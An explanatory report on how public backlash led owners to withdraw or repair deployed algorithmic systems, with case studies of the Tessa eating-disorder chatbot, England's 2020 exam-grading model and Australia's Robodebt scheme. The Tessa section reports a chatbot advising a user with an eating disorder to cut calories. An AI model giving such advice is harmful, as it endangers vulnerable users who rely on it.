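# When public backlash forced the withdrawal of deployed AI systems, and what that predicts

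## From complaint to withdrawal: the basic process

Organisations sometimes switch off a deployed AI system because the public objects to it. In July 2026, Google disabled a Google Earth feature that generated artificial images over satellite pictures, one day after announcing it (Schenck, 2026, *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation*). Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used a formula to raise debts against welfare recipients, ran for years before the government ended it.

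Backlash is public criticism of a deployed system that puts pressure on its owner. It may come from users, affected people, campaigners, journalists or politicians. The owner is the organisation with the power to keep the system running or switch it off, and is often not the organisation that built it. For example, a charity may offer a chatbot that a software company runs, and a police force may buy face recognition from a vendor. If the police force stops using the product, the vendor can still sell it to other cities.

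### What counts as a withdrawal

A withdrawal happens when the owner stops using or offering a system or feature, by choice or because a court or a law requires it. In a repair, the owner changes the system but keeps it running. For example, Epic, an American health-records company, rebuilt its tool for predicting sepsis after outside researchers found flaws in it. The new version used different inputs and predicted a different target, but it was still a repair because hospitals could go on using a sepsis predictor from Epic.

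Some critics object to a system's existence and would object just as much if it worked well. Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Fall of an Algorithm* that a more accurate surveillance tool may still violate people's civil rights.

Temporary pauses are harder to classify because they look like withdrawals at first. Google said it would bring the Google Earth feature back with stricter safeguards, which would make its removal a pause. Whether a pause becomes a withdrawal depends on what the owner does later, so any count of withdrawals depends on when the researcher checked. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) excluded systems that owners had only updated or later reinstated, which left 91 abandoned systems among 2,109 entries in a public collection of AI incidents. Some cases don't fit a single category. A judge ordered São Paulo's metro to suspend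 a face recognition system, and within the year the operator had deployed a new one that it said complied with the law. Johnson and colleagues' *Fall of an Algorithm Case Database* lists that system as abandoned by a court, repaired and "complicated".

Cancelling a system before launch is different from withdrawing one already in use. Missouri published its plan for a formula to decide who qualified for home care, outside researchers found that it would cause severe cuts, and the state dropped it before it cut anyone's care. Johnson and colleagues count such cases as "abandonment", a broader term than withdrawal that also includes decisions to stop designing or developing a system.

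This report also uses "AI system" broadly, to cover both formulas written by hand and machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data. Public disputes have involved both, and the people affected often could not tell which they faced. Hand-written formulas can also be hard to explain. When one in Arkansas cut a disabled resident's hours of home care, nobody in the state administration could explain why.

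### Six phases

Johnson and colleagues collected news reports, court papers, social media posts and other public material on 40 campaigns against algorithms. They put the events of each campaign in order and found six kinds of event that recurred, which they call discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death.

In *discovery*, outsiders learn that a system exists, or that it does harm. This can happen long after the system is first used. Pittsburgh began a trial of predictive policing, software that forecasts where crime will occur, in February 2017. Residents could first learn of it in October 2018, when researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published an evaluation.

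*Diagnosis* means gathering evidence. Critics may run an audit, a systematic test of the system's outputs or effects, or use public-records requests to find out who designed the system and whom they consulted. An audit is easy when anybody can type a question into the system and read the answer. It is much harder when only an official can run the software, or when the owner won't say what information goes in. Critics of Missouri's home-care formula faced this problem, so they worked with nurses, who filled out assessments for 1,200 patients so that researchers could estimate how the formula would affect those patients.

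*Dissemination* carries the criticism to a wider audience. Every street protest among the 40 cases was about a system meant for a particular place, such as a city or a block of flats. Criticism of products with users scattered across the world spread online.

*Dialogue* covers the owner's response, which can take place in a courtroom or in the comments under a post. Owners often denied the harm at first and later retracted the denial. They sometimes moved the conversation out of public view. After a man's complaint that Zoom's virtual backgrounds worked badly for people with darker skin went viral, the company invited him to a call. He came away reassured, but the public did not learn what Zoom had committed to.

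At the *decision* stage, the owner repairs the system, leaves it alone or withdraws it, unless a court or legislature decides instead. Several owners tried repair first and withdrew the system later. The *death* stage covers everything afterwards. People live with the decisions the system produced, some seek compensation, and the software may reappear elsewhere under another name.

The phases can repeat, overlap or be skipped. Johnson and colleagues offer them as a description of past campaigns and don't promise that the same steps will work in the next one. Their evidence on the decision phase is also limited, because public documents show the reasons owners gave, and an owner who acted because of cost or shareholder pressure may never have said so.

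### One case from start to finish

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa. The following timeline draws on Johnson and colleagues, with further details from Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023).

- **February 2022.** NEDA releases Tessa as a free service. The researchers who designed it had written all its replies in advance, because they did not trust AI with such vulnerable people.
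- **During 2022.** Cass, the company that operates Tessa, adds a feature that generates new answers. NEDA later says that nobody told it; Cass says the contract covered the change.
- **October 2022.** The head of another eating-disorder charity complains, with screenshots, that Tessa recommends "healthy" snacks and warns against "unhealthy" ones. The wording soon disappears. Tessa stays online.
- **24 May 2023.** The public radio network NPR reports that NEDA is closing its helpline, which people staffed, and promoting Tessa.
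- **29 May 2023.** Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, posts that Tessa's replies advised her to lose one to two pounds a week and to eat 500 to 1,000 calories a day less than she burned. The post goes viral.
- **30 May 2023.** NEDA takes Tessa down "until further notice".

Tessa was shut down one day after the post according to press reports, or two days after it according to Johnson and colleagues. Discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue and decision all took place within a long weekend, after Tessa had run for fifteen months without a public scandal. One psychologist, Alexis Conason, made the diagnosis by trying the chatbot and re-creating the problem, as Fortune (2023) reported. The dialogue consisted largely of a NEDA vice-president calling Maxwell's account "a flat out lie" and deleting the comment when Maxwell sent screenshots. *Eating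 Disorder Helpline Disables Chatbot for 'Harmful' Responses After Firing Human Staff* (2023), a Vice article stored in the AI Incident Database's entry on Tessa, describes that exchange.

The October complaint, which NEDA received privately, led to a repair, while Maxwell's public complaint led to a withdrawal. Publicity was not the only difference, since the advice in May was plainly worse and the closure of the helpline had already drawn reporters. But the contrast fits a pattern across the 40 cases, in which complaints that owners settled privately were less likely to end in a fix or a withdrawal.

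Tessa also shows that some harms are much easier to attribute, or trace to the system that caused them, than others. A single screenshot was enough here because it showed both the system and its bad advice. NEDA and Cass kept arguing about which of them was to blame, but the source of the advice was clear. The extent of the harm was harder to establish. About 2,500 people had used Tessa, and outsiders couldn't tell how many of them had received the same advice, as Maxwell pointed out in a later post that Gizmodo reported.

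Maxwell could take a screenshot because she was a user, someone who operates a system. A subject is someone a system produces a decision about, often without their knowledge. The residents of Pittsburgh were subjects of the policing forecasts, so they had no screen to photograph, and for twenty months they had no reason to ask for one. Johnson and colleagues found that systems with direct users were withdrawn sooner.

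### Where the known cases come from

Johnson and colleagues found Tessa by searching the AI Incident Database, and most research on withdrawals starts with a similar source. An incident database is a public collection of reported AI harms, compiled mostly from news stories. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes how two of the largest work.

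The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers, most of whom send in articles they have read about something that went wrong. Human editors then decide whether each article describes an incident, which they define as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. The database held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues examined it. A small group of 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions.

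The other collection belongs to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Its monitor automatically collects clusters of news articles and uses language models to sort them into incidents, "hazards" that could plausibly lead to incidents, and irrelevant material. It listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The larger figure is partly due to the software grouping articles within a four-day window, so a story that newspapers return to weeks later can be counted again as a new event.

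A third collection, the AIAAIC repository, also depends on volunteers and public reports. It supplied the 2,109 entries that Chappidi and Singh searched.

Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel of six filters that a harm must pass through before it appears in any of these databases. The harm must be detectable, somebody must recognise it as an AI failure, a record of it must survive, the record must reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition. The biases at each filter multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shocking chatbot reply has a 90% chance of passing each filter and a slow harm has a 50% chance. About 53% of the shocking replies would end up in a database, compared with about 1.6% of the slow harms. The shocking reply would be less than twice as likely to pass any single filter, but about 34 times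 as likely to enter the record.

Mengesha and colleagues give an example of a failure that easily gets public attention, in which an American chatbot produces something shocking that goes viral and the company issues a statement. The Tessa case matches this almost exactly. Their example of a failure that gets missed is a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes, in a country where English is not the main language. No resident can afford to pursue a case, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having named the pattern.

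Some of this loss comes from how the databases define an incident. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that the two databases it used treat an incident as a single event, and that AIAAIC requires the event to be "sudden". Harm that builds up over months involves no such event. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, says its sources probably under-count harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot and subtle persuasion. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), databases built on media coverage also over-represent large companies in the English-speaking world.

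One study suggests how wide the gap can be. Mengesha and colleagues asked how often chatbots had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in Americans who sought support for them. They found two matching entries for 2024 in the AI Incident Database, but estimated from usage figures that there were about 2.4 million such conversations. The comparison is loose, because the estimate applies OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot and counts poor replies that may not have caused injury. Still, even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, the database captured almost none of these conversations. Outsiders could attempt the calculation only because OpenAI, the owner of ChatGPT, had chosen to publish data on its users.

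This is a selection effect, because the cases available for study are not typical of all cases. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) write in *From Incidents to Insights* that incident data usually reflect how people report more than how often incidents happen. The 40 campaigns have the same problem. Johnson and colleagues looked beyond the databases, consulted activists and searched specifically for cases outside the United States and Europe. They also included 16 systems that campaigns had failed to remove, so they could compare successful campaigns with failed ones. But they needed enough public material to build a timeline, and every case involved critics who had noticed something and said so. The 24 systems that were removed therefore don't show what share of harmful systems are removed.

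The record is likely to contain few cases of two kinds of harm. A diffuse harm spreads over so many people, or harms each of them so little, that no one person has a clear case. A hidden harm cannot be observed by the people it affects, because the system, its use or its effects are concealed from them. In the Tessa case, one person could see the harm, name the system and show both to thousands of others in an afternoon. Which steps from harm to withdrawal fail when nobody can do that?

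## Exam grades in 2020: a harm that everyone saw on the same day

In August 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, dropped a grading formula four days after about 275,000 pupils received results from it. The pupils were subject to the formula but did not use it themselves, and owners tend to withdraw such systems slowly, so the speed of this withdrawal needs explaining.

### Why a formula set the grades

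A levels are the exams that most English pupils bound for university take at 18, usually in three subjects. Grades run from A* to E, with U for a fail. Universities make most of their offers before grades are known, on condition that the applicant reaches certain grades. On 18 March 2020 the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator, had advised holding them with social distancing. Its chair, Roger Taylor, told MPs in the Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020) that Williamson cancelled them without consulting Ofqual further. Williamson then directed Ofqual to produce grades that followed a similar pattern to those of earlier years.

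Ofqual asked teachers for the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved, and for a ranking of the pupils in each subject. In its interim report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, published on results day, Ofqual explained why it did not just award the teachers' grades. Those grades would have raised the share of A-level entries at A or A* from 25.2% to 37.7% in one year. The year before, that share had changed by about one percentage point.

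Honest predictions could produce a jump like this. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how a pupil would perform on a good day. Taylor gave the MPs an example of 1,000 pupils who each have an 80% chance of an A. All of them can reasonably think of themselves as A-grade pupils, but in a normal year about 200 would miss the grade. Research suggested that teachers are better at ranking pupils than at predicting their grades, so Ofqual kept the teachers' rankings and, for most pupils, replaced the grades.

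### How the formula worked

For each school and subject, the model first worked out what share of pupils should get each grade:

$$P_{kj} = c_{kj} + r_j\,(q_{kj} - p_{kj})$$

- $P_{kj}$ is the share of pupils at school $j$ who should get grade $k$ or better in 2020.
- $c_{kj}$ is the share who got grade $k$ or better at that school in recent years (three years, for A levels).
- $p_{kj}$ is the share of those past pupils who would have got grade $k$ or better if they had done as well as pupils across the country with similar results at 16.
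- $q_{kj}$ is the same expectation for the 2020 pupils.
- $r_j$ is the proportion of pupils whose earlier results the exam boards could find, taking the past or the 2020 figure, whichever is lower.

The bracket raises the school's record if the new class had stronger earlier results than previous classes, and lowers it if they were weaker. In Ofqual's example, 42.7% of a school's past pupils achieved a B or better. National patterns implied 38.3% at that level for those pupils and 43.7% for the 2020 class, and $r$ was 0.89. The prediction was therefore 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3), or about 47.5%.

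This equation does not use the grades that teachers predicted. It gives the share of pupils at each grade, and the exam boards then assigned the grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. Suppose that, for a class of 20, the share of A grades is 15% and the share of A*s is zero. The three highest-ranked pupils get an A. The fourth gets a B, even if the teacher predicted an A for that pupil and would have predicted the same in any other school. The same was true at the bottom of the class. Ofqual's example school had 35 pupils and a predicted pass rate of 96.9%, so the pupil ranked 35th got a U at this step.

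Finally, the exam boards placed all pupils on an artificial mark scale and set national cut-offs, which could change the grade of a pupil close to a boundary.

*Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a paper on the concept of algorithmic bias, argues that it was reasonable to adjust teachers' grades using a school's past results, but unfair to make individual grades follow those results in such detail, because a grade is supposed to reflect what one person achieved.

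### The exemption for small classes

A school that enters four pupils for Latin has too short a record to predict anything. Ofqual measured size with the harmonic mean of the 2020 entry and the total entry over the past years, an average that stays nearer the smaller number:

$$H = \left(\frac{0.5}{n_{\text{2020}}} + \frac{0.5}{n_{\text{past}}}\right)^{-1}$$

The boards used only the teachers' grades if $H$ was below 5 and only the model's grades if it was above 15. Between those values, they blended the two, giving the teachers' grades steadily less weight as $H$ rose. A class of eight with 24 past pupils has an $H$ of 12, so its teachers' grades counted for 30%.

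Pupils in small classes did better because teachers' grades were generous. Ofqual expected this and considered lowering everyone else's results to keep the national totals level, but decided against it because that would have penalised pupils in large classes for the generosity shown to others. The effect varied by subject. Among pupils with earlier results on file, the share at A or above was 19.7 percentage points above the national prediction in Latin and 0.4 points above it in maths.

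It also varied by type of school. The following table is based on Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), published that December. The second column is calculated from its counts of entries in small classes.

| Type of school | Entries in exempt small classes | Grades the model lowered | Change in A*/A share since 2019, model grades | Same change, final grades |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
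| Independent (private) | 8.3% | 33.8% | +5.4 points | +17.1 points |
| Comprehensive | 5.4% | 41.2% | +2.7 | +13.2 |
| Academy (state-funded) | 4.4% | 39.7% | +2.3 | +12.8 |
| Further education college | 5.9% | 45.6% | +1.5 | +11.6 |
| Sixth-form college | 0.6% | 39.8% | +0.2 | +9.7 |

An entry from a private school was about 14 times as likely to be exempt as one from a sixth-form college, which teaches many 16- to 18-year-olds in big classes. But the exemption can't explain the whole pattern. Further education colleges had more exempt entries than average and still had the most grades lowered, probably because the grades their teachers gave were further above the colleges' past results. Comprehensives also gained slightly more in proportion than private schools, from a much lower base.

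### From results day to reversal

The Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank, published a warning before results day, in *Ofqual's Summer Symposium, Slide 12*, that exam boards might overrule as many as 30% of teachers' grades. According to its chair, Robert Halfon, the Education Committee had also raised possible unfairness to some institutions in a report on 7 July. The model went ahead despite these warnings. As evidence of broad support for it, the Department for Education's *Misleading A level claims debunked* (2020) cited more than 12,000 responses to Ofqual's consultation and the backing of several large teaching unions. Three days before the results, in *Looking ahead to A level results* (2020), Ofqual was still objecting to newspapers' use of the word "downgraded".

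Pupils got their grades on Thursday 13 August. The model had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades, left 58.7% alone and raised 2.2%. Most cuts were of one grade, but 3.5% of all entries fell by two or more. Because most pupils take several subjects, about 67% of A-level pupils had at least one grade lowered. National results still rose, with the share of entries graded A or A* up 2.4 percentage points from 2019.

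The day before results came out, Williamson had promised that pupils could appeal using their grades in mock exams, the practice papers that schools set. Ofqual doubted that mock results were comparable between schools. It published rules for these appeals at about three o'clock on Saturday 15 August. Taylor told the MPs that the department had agreed to the rules, but that Williamson telephoned that evening to say they did not match his policy. The board met at around ten that night, and Ofqual took the rules down. By then Ofqual thought that appeals based on mocks would give 85% to 90% of candidates their teacher's grade anyway, and would leave out a small number who had no suitable mock result. On Sunday evening it decided to abandon the model.

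On Monday, *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual* (Taylor, 2020) announced that every pupil would receive the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's grade. For 97.8% of A-level entries, that was the teacher's grade. The decision also covered GCSEs, the exams taken at 16, whose results were due that Thursday. The model had lowered 37.7% of GCSE grades, roughly 1.8 million, but the exam boards never issued the lowered grades. Of the 40 campaigns that Johnson and colleagues studied, this was one of very few in which the system's owner replaced past decisions wholesale.

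### Scotland, Ireland and the International Baccalaureate

Scotland had already gone through the same sequence, publishing moderated results on 4 August and restoring teachers' grades on 11 August after critics said its method had penalised pupils in poor areas. Ofqual still went ahead. Taylor told the committee that Ofqual had checked whether its own model penalised such pupils and believed it did not, and that a change of policy needed ministers' agreement. Williamson responded to Scotland's reversal with the mock-exam appeal. Wales and Northern Ireland also withdrew similar models.

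Ireland published its Leaving Certificate grades in September, later than its neighbours, so it had time to learn from them. Shortly before results day, the government removed schools' past results from its model. It kept the rest of the standardisation, which still lowered about one grade in six, and accepted higher grades overall than in 2019. The government thus repaired the model instead of withdrawing it. Roger Taylor claimed in his *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee* that a better algorithm would not have made the outcome significantly more acceptable. But Ireland stopped tying pupils' grades to their school's record and lowered fewer grades, and its results stood. A fair comparison is difficult because Ireland had also watched three weeks of British argument, but Taylor's claim looks too strong.

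The International Baccalaureate (IB), a school-leaving diploma run by a private foundation and taught in many countries, also used a model. *The State of AI Ethics Report* (October 2020), summarising an article in Wired, describes students who lost university offers and scholarships. It also describes the same difficulty with small schools, for which the IB borrowed data from other schools, whereas Ofqual relied on teachers. The foundation defended its method, then adjusted it in August so that some grades rose and none fell, but it did not switch entirely to teachers' predictions.

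Like English pupils, IB students received their results on one day, could compare them with predicted grades and had university places at stake. But they were spread across many countries and had no single government to pressure, which may be why they won only a partial correction.

### What made the harm visible

Because the results came out on the same day, much of the evidence that campaigners normally take months to gather was available at once. Pupils who might have blamed a bad grade on luck could see the same thing happening to their friends. Heads could compare whole year groups, and did so within hours. Schools Week's *A level results 2020* (2020) reported a survey by the Sixth Form Colleges Association in which almost half of principals said their grades were "much lower" than those they had submitted. Ofqual published the national figure that morning together with the formula,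 so critics did not need an audit to find it.

The teacher's grade gave each pupil something to compare the result with. Ordinary exams show how much this matters. In a normal year, a script does not always get the grade that a senior examiner would have given it. Ofqual found that the chance of this happening was in a similar range to its model's error rate in tests on 2019 data. If so, exams give large numbers of pupils a wrong grade every summer, but those pupils have no second grade to compare it with, and no government has had to withdraw exams because of these errors.

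The comparison makes the model look better than it was, because Ofqual's tests assumed that teachers would rank their pupils perfectly. A pupil who sits an exam also has a chance to influence the result, and Taylor came to think that no grading process could keep public confidence without that chance. The 2020 pupils had both grievances, so the case can't show which mattered more.

Ofqual had asked universities to keep places open until 7 September for pupils who appealed, according to SCTP's *Ofqual Chair's View on Exam Grading this Summer*, a notice about Ofqual's letters to admissions staff. Pupils could sit real exams in the autumn, but that was too late for most university courses starting that year. A wrong grade that took a year to correct would therefore have harmed a pupil about as much as one that was never corrected. The deadline also put pressure on the system's owner, because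 each day of argument over appeals left more places in doubt.

The people affected were good at making their case. Johnson and colleagues list the pupils' street protests among the few in-person demonstrations in their collection. Parents, head teachers and MPs from both main parties supported the pupils, all of whom lived in some MP's constituency. It is hard to say how much this advocacy mattered, because school-leavers in every country had similar advocates.

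The availability of replacement grades best explains why the algorithm's grades were withdrawn so quickly. Exam boards had held more than five million grades and ranking positions from teachers since June. Switching to the teachers' grades required a decision and some data processing, whereas allowing appeals based on mock exams required new rules, new evidence from every school and a judgment on each appeal. Ofqual tried the mock-exam option for one afternoon. If it had discarded the teachers' grades after using the rankings, it would have had no replacement grades to issue on Monday.

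### Was the backlash right?

The prime minister, Boris Johnson, blamed a "mutant algorithm" (quoted in Camden, *Fundamental mistake to believe algorithm grades would ever be acceptable to public*). The phrase suggests a malfunction, but Ofqual maintained that the model had worked as designed, and much of its evidence holds up.

The defence is correct about grade inflation. Once the teachers' grades stood, the share of A-level entries at A or above was 12.9 percentage points higher than in 2019. Among pupils taking three subjects, the number with three A*s rose from 3,007 to 7,754. In the December analysis, Ofqual also compared both sets of GCSE grades with scores from the National Reference Test, which a sample of 16-year-olds sits each year in English and maths. At the boundary between grades 6 and 7 in English, the test agreed with the model's grades for 83.8% of pupils and with the final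 grades for 81.3%. In 2019, with real exams, the figure was 84.1%. The differences at the other boundaries were not statistically significant. The grades that replaced the model's were therefore no more accurate on this measure, and possibly a little less. The check covers only two GCSE subjects and no A levels.

The argument about social class is more tangled. The education department confirmed the day after results that the gap between teachers' grades and model grades, at C and above, was 10.42% for pupils from lower socio-economic groups and 8.34% for those from higher ones. Critics took this as proof of bias. Ofqual replied that what counts is the grade a pupil ends up with, and that the relationship between background and final results had barely moved from earlier years. Both can be true if teachers had been more generous to poorer pupils. Restoring the teachers' grades did not close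 the gap with private schools either. In 2019 private schools led comprehensives by 23.8 points in the share of grades at A or above. Under the model the lead was 26.6 points, and after the reversal it was 27.7. (As a ratio it shrank, from 2.2 times the comprehensive share to 1.8.)

But these arguments are about averages, and a university offer depends on one person's grade. Ofqual reported that for 51 of 55 A levels, excluding very small entries, the model was right to within one grade for more than 90% of pupils, but one grade often decides whether a pupil gets a place. Ofqual also knew that the model would give some strong pupils at schools with weak records grades that were too low. Taylor put these at about 0.2% of grades and had planned to leave them to appeals, because identifying them required human judgment. That would be around 1,400 A-level grades, against some 280,000 that the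 model lowered. The great majority of disappointed pupils were therefore among the 200 in Taylor's thousand, rather than anomalies that a better appeals process would have caught. The model had no evidence from pupils' own work to determine which 200 they should be.

### The harms that nobody could point to

The protests were about lowered grades, but pupils had no evidence of other errors in the same system. In large classes, the teacher's ranking of pupils decided who got which grade, and teachers had instructions not to disclose it. If a teacher ranked a pupil ninth instead of fifth, through dislike or an honest mistake, the pupil would have seen a grade that matched the school's history and perhaps the teacher's prediction as well. Ofqual's accuracy tests could not detect such errors because they assumed the ranking was correct.

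Pupils with strict teachers were also at a disadvantage. Earlier research that Ofqual cited found that about one in six teacher estimates was too low. The model raised only 2.2% of A-level grades, and after the reversal those increases were the only correction left. Pupils with cautious teachers then competed for university places against pupils whose teachers had estimated what they would get on a good day. Before the reversal, pupils in large classes had faced a similar disadvantage against pupils in small classes, which were exempt from the model. MPs complained about that overall pattern, but no applicant could know that they had lost a particular place to somebody with a more generous grade.

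The switch to teachers' grades also affected whole groups of students. Ofqual's *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* found that boys' previous slight lead over girls at A level narrowed. This may be because teachers favoured girls or because exams had favoured boys, and no student could have detected either from their own results. Taylor acknowledged in his written statement that the following year's applicants would compete for the same opportunities as people holding the inflated grades. Those applicants did not yet have results to protest about when ministers made the decision.

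## Welfare and benefits systems: a harm that arrived one letter at a time

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government sent welfare recipients letters about alleged debts under a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The letters arrived one at a time, and recipients had no easy way to learn whether other people's were wrong, whereas English pupils got their grades on one morning and could compare them within hours. The scheme unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to Murphy (2021), the judgment in the class action *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*.

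Benefit systems in Michigan, Arkansas, Idaho and the Netherlands also harmed people who at first knew only about their own case. In each place, people began to suspect the system itself only after someone had collected the cases.

### How Robodebt created false debts

Australian law sets many welfare payments fortnight by fortnight. Recipients who work report their earnings for each fortnight to Centrelink, the government's payments office, and receive less for fortnights when they earn more. Employers give the tax office a worker's total pay for a longer period, often a whole year. Robodebt's software divided that total equally among the fortnights, a method called income averaging, and compared each share with the earnings the person had reported for that fortnight. If the share was larger, the software treated the difference as undeclared income.

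A casual worker might stay on an employer's books all year but get shifts only in the first half, earning A$2,000 a fortnight, or A$26,000 in total. For the other 13 fortnights, the worker claims benefits and correctly reports no earnings. The software divides A$26,000 by 26 and treats the worker as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight, so it counts A$1,000 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights without work.

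Now suppose, using invented figures, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. Earnings of A$1,000 would reduce the benefit by A$450, so the software would calculate a debt of 13 × A$450, or A$5,850, even though the person had reported every dollar. Centrelink also charged a 10% "recovery fee" on such debts, according to *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024), by the head of Australia's administrative tribunal. The fee would bring the bill to A$6,435.

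Averaging lowers the income figure for the working fortnights by as much as it raises the figure for the others. But this worker claimed no benefits while working, so only the errors in the government's favour have any effect. The method is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but few of the people it affected did. In *Robo-Debt Illegality*, the law professor Terry Carney (2018) wrote that most robodebts involved half a dozen jobs or more. Carney compared averaging to working out one fortnight's rainfall by dividing the annual total by 26.

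Before Robodebt, Centrelink compared its records with the tax office's, but only to choose files for staff to check. Officers took the cases that looked most like overpayments and often asked the recipient or the employer for more information. About 7% of the discrepancies ended in a debt, according to Carney. Under Robodebt, software pursued the discrepancies automatically and officers no longer made these enquiries.

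The government expected the budget package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt itself. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. But the proposal that went to cabinet ministers in March 2015 left averaging out and said that no new legislation was necessary. A royal commission, a public inquiry with power to demand documents and testimony, later established this sequence. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment approving a second settlement, quotes the commission's findings at length. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a manager at the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, had intentionally misled Social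 Services officials while they prepared the proposal.

### Why people paid debts they did not owe

The first letter told recipients that their reported income differed from the tax office's figures and asked them to confirm or correct it by a deadline. If they did not reply, or could not prove what they had earned, Centrelink used the averaged figures and demanded repayment, which reversed the burden of proof. Carney argued that the law required Centrelink to show that a debt existed and how large it was, and that a recipient's failure to disprove a debt could not create one.

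Disproving a debt was often impractical because some debts dated back to 2010 and many former employers had closed or would not help. Recipients worried that they had done something wrong, assumed that Centrelink knew what it was doing, and paid to end the matter. The government took repayments out of current benefits or tax refunds. If people did not respond, it referred them to debt collectors.

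Even a sceptical recipient could not easily tell a faulty system from a personal mistake, because some of the letters led to accurate debts. The class action covered about 648,000 people, and Murphy found that the government had assessed the debts of about 202,000 of them largely from payslips, bank statements and other information they had supplied. A recipient needed several years of old payslips to check a debt, whereas an English pupil could compare the formula's grade with the teacher's.

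### The outcry of early 2017 and what it achieved

Centrelink opened the scheme's online platform in September 2016, and complaints soon reached people who saw more than one case. In *Royal Commission blows lid on Robodebt* (2023), Andrew Wilkie, a member of parliament, recalled hearing from many distressed constituents in 2016 and raising the alarm with ministers and the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government agencies. Volunteers began the #NotMyDebt campaign over the New Year weekend to explain how to appeal and give people somewhere to publish their stories. It collected more than 1,220 stories in nearly three years, according to RealKM, a website about knowledge management. That was fewer than three for every thousand people with an unlawful debt, but the stories let recipients compare their own letters with other people's.

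The scheme's owner responded in January 2017 by pausing it to make improvements. The royal commission found that Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, used information about welfare recipients in the media to distract from the scheme's problems, and that this discouraged criticism. After that, people who depended on the department for their income had good reason to fear speaking to a reporter.

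The Ombudsman concluded in April 2017 that the scheme complied with the law. Nine years later, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. According to the royal commission, Wilson had met the Ombudsman's staff without mentioning the 2014 legal advice. Officials later gave the Ombudsman the advice but falsely said the scheme had changed since the lawyers wrote it. Carney, writing before any of this was public, blamed the Ombudsman for not pressing officials on whether the scheme was legal. Both accounts can be true, since an investigator who had demanded a full legal justification would have been harder to mislead.

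After the Ombudsman's report, the scheme resumed. The outcry had improved how Centrelink ran it, but the averaging that caused the false debts continued. The royal commission thought the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the start of 2017, and that the government should have abandoned or drastically changed it then. The scheme continued for almost three more years.

### Appeals that set no precedent

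Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and many who did won. Kyrou reported that between 2016 and 2022 the tribunal's first tier questioned the use of averaging in 431 decisions and accepted it in about 114. Roughly four in five of these decisions therefore went against Centrelink. The government knew early about the adverse decisions, of which Murphy counted about 29 by the end of May 2017.

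These decisions had little effect beyond the person who had appealed. First-tier hearings were private, with only the recipient present, and the tribunal did not publish the results. Centrelink could have appealed to the second tier, which usually published its decisions, but never did in these cases. It cancelled or recalculated the winner's debt and kept using the same method for everyone else. It did not tell later applicants, or the tribunal members hearing their cases, about the earlier rulings. In May 2018 a government lawyer advised against appealing one loss because an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

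Carney knew this from serving as a tribunal member. In March 2017, he ruled that averaging could not establish a debt. He had asked the department to answer specific legal questions, but it left two unanswered and did not attend the hearing. After the ruling, the department's lawyers found no grounds for challenging his decision.

Kyrou argued that a bill then before parliament would have led the tribunal to act on Robodebt by March 2017, 32 months before the government gave in. The bill required the tribunal to publish important decisions and report systemic problems to ministers. Kyrou had an interest in the new arrangements working, and an agency might still avoid an unwelcome ruling by dropping the debt in dispute. Still, the estimate indicates how long the secrecy of appeals may have prolonged the scheme. The tribunal had identified the flaw within two years of the scheme's start, but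 most recipients had no way to find out.

### The test cases

Lawyers at Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded body that represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, also concluded early that the scheme was unlawful. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *Beyond Robodebt*, they raised their concerns with the government and the media, and decided to go to court after seeing no change that addressed them.

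In April 2018 Carney was still asking why nobody had brought such a case. Courts usually expect people to use up their other appeals first, and those who did tended to win, which left them with no debt to sue over. People in difficulty also had many reasons not to become the public face of a lawsuit. Some welfare-rights groups had the expertise, but a public campaign could have endangered the government grants that funded their everyday casework. Even so, Carney thought legal aid bodies and the large law firms that take some cases for free should have done more.

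Victoria Legal Aid eventually found two clients, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato. Centrelink removed both women's debts while their cases were under way. Amato's debt had been A$2,754, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *Centrelink waives another robo-debt as legal challenge continues* (2019). SBS's *Government defeated in landmark robo-debt test case* reported that it fell to A$1.48 when Centrelink recalculated it from her actual pay. Her case remained listed for a hearing in December 2019, so the legal question was still open after the debt was wiped.

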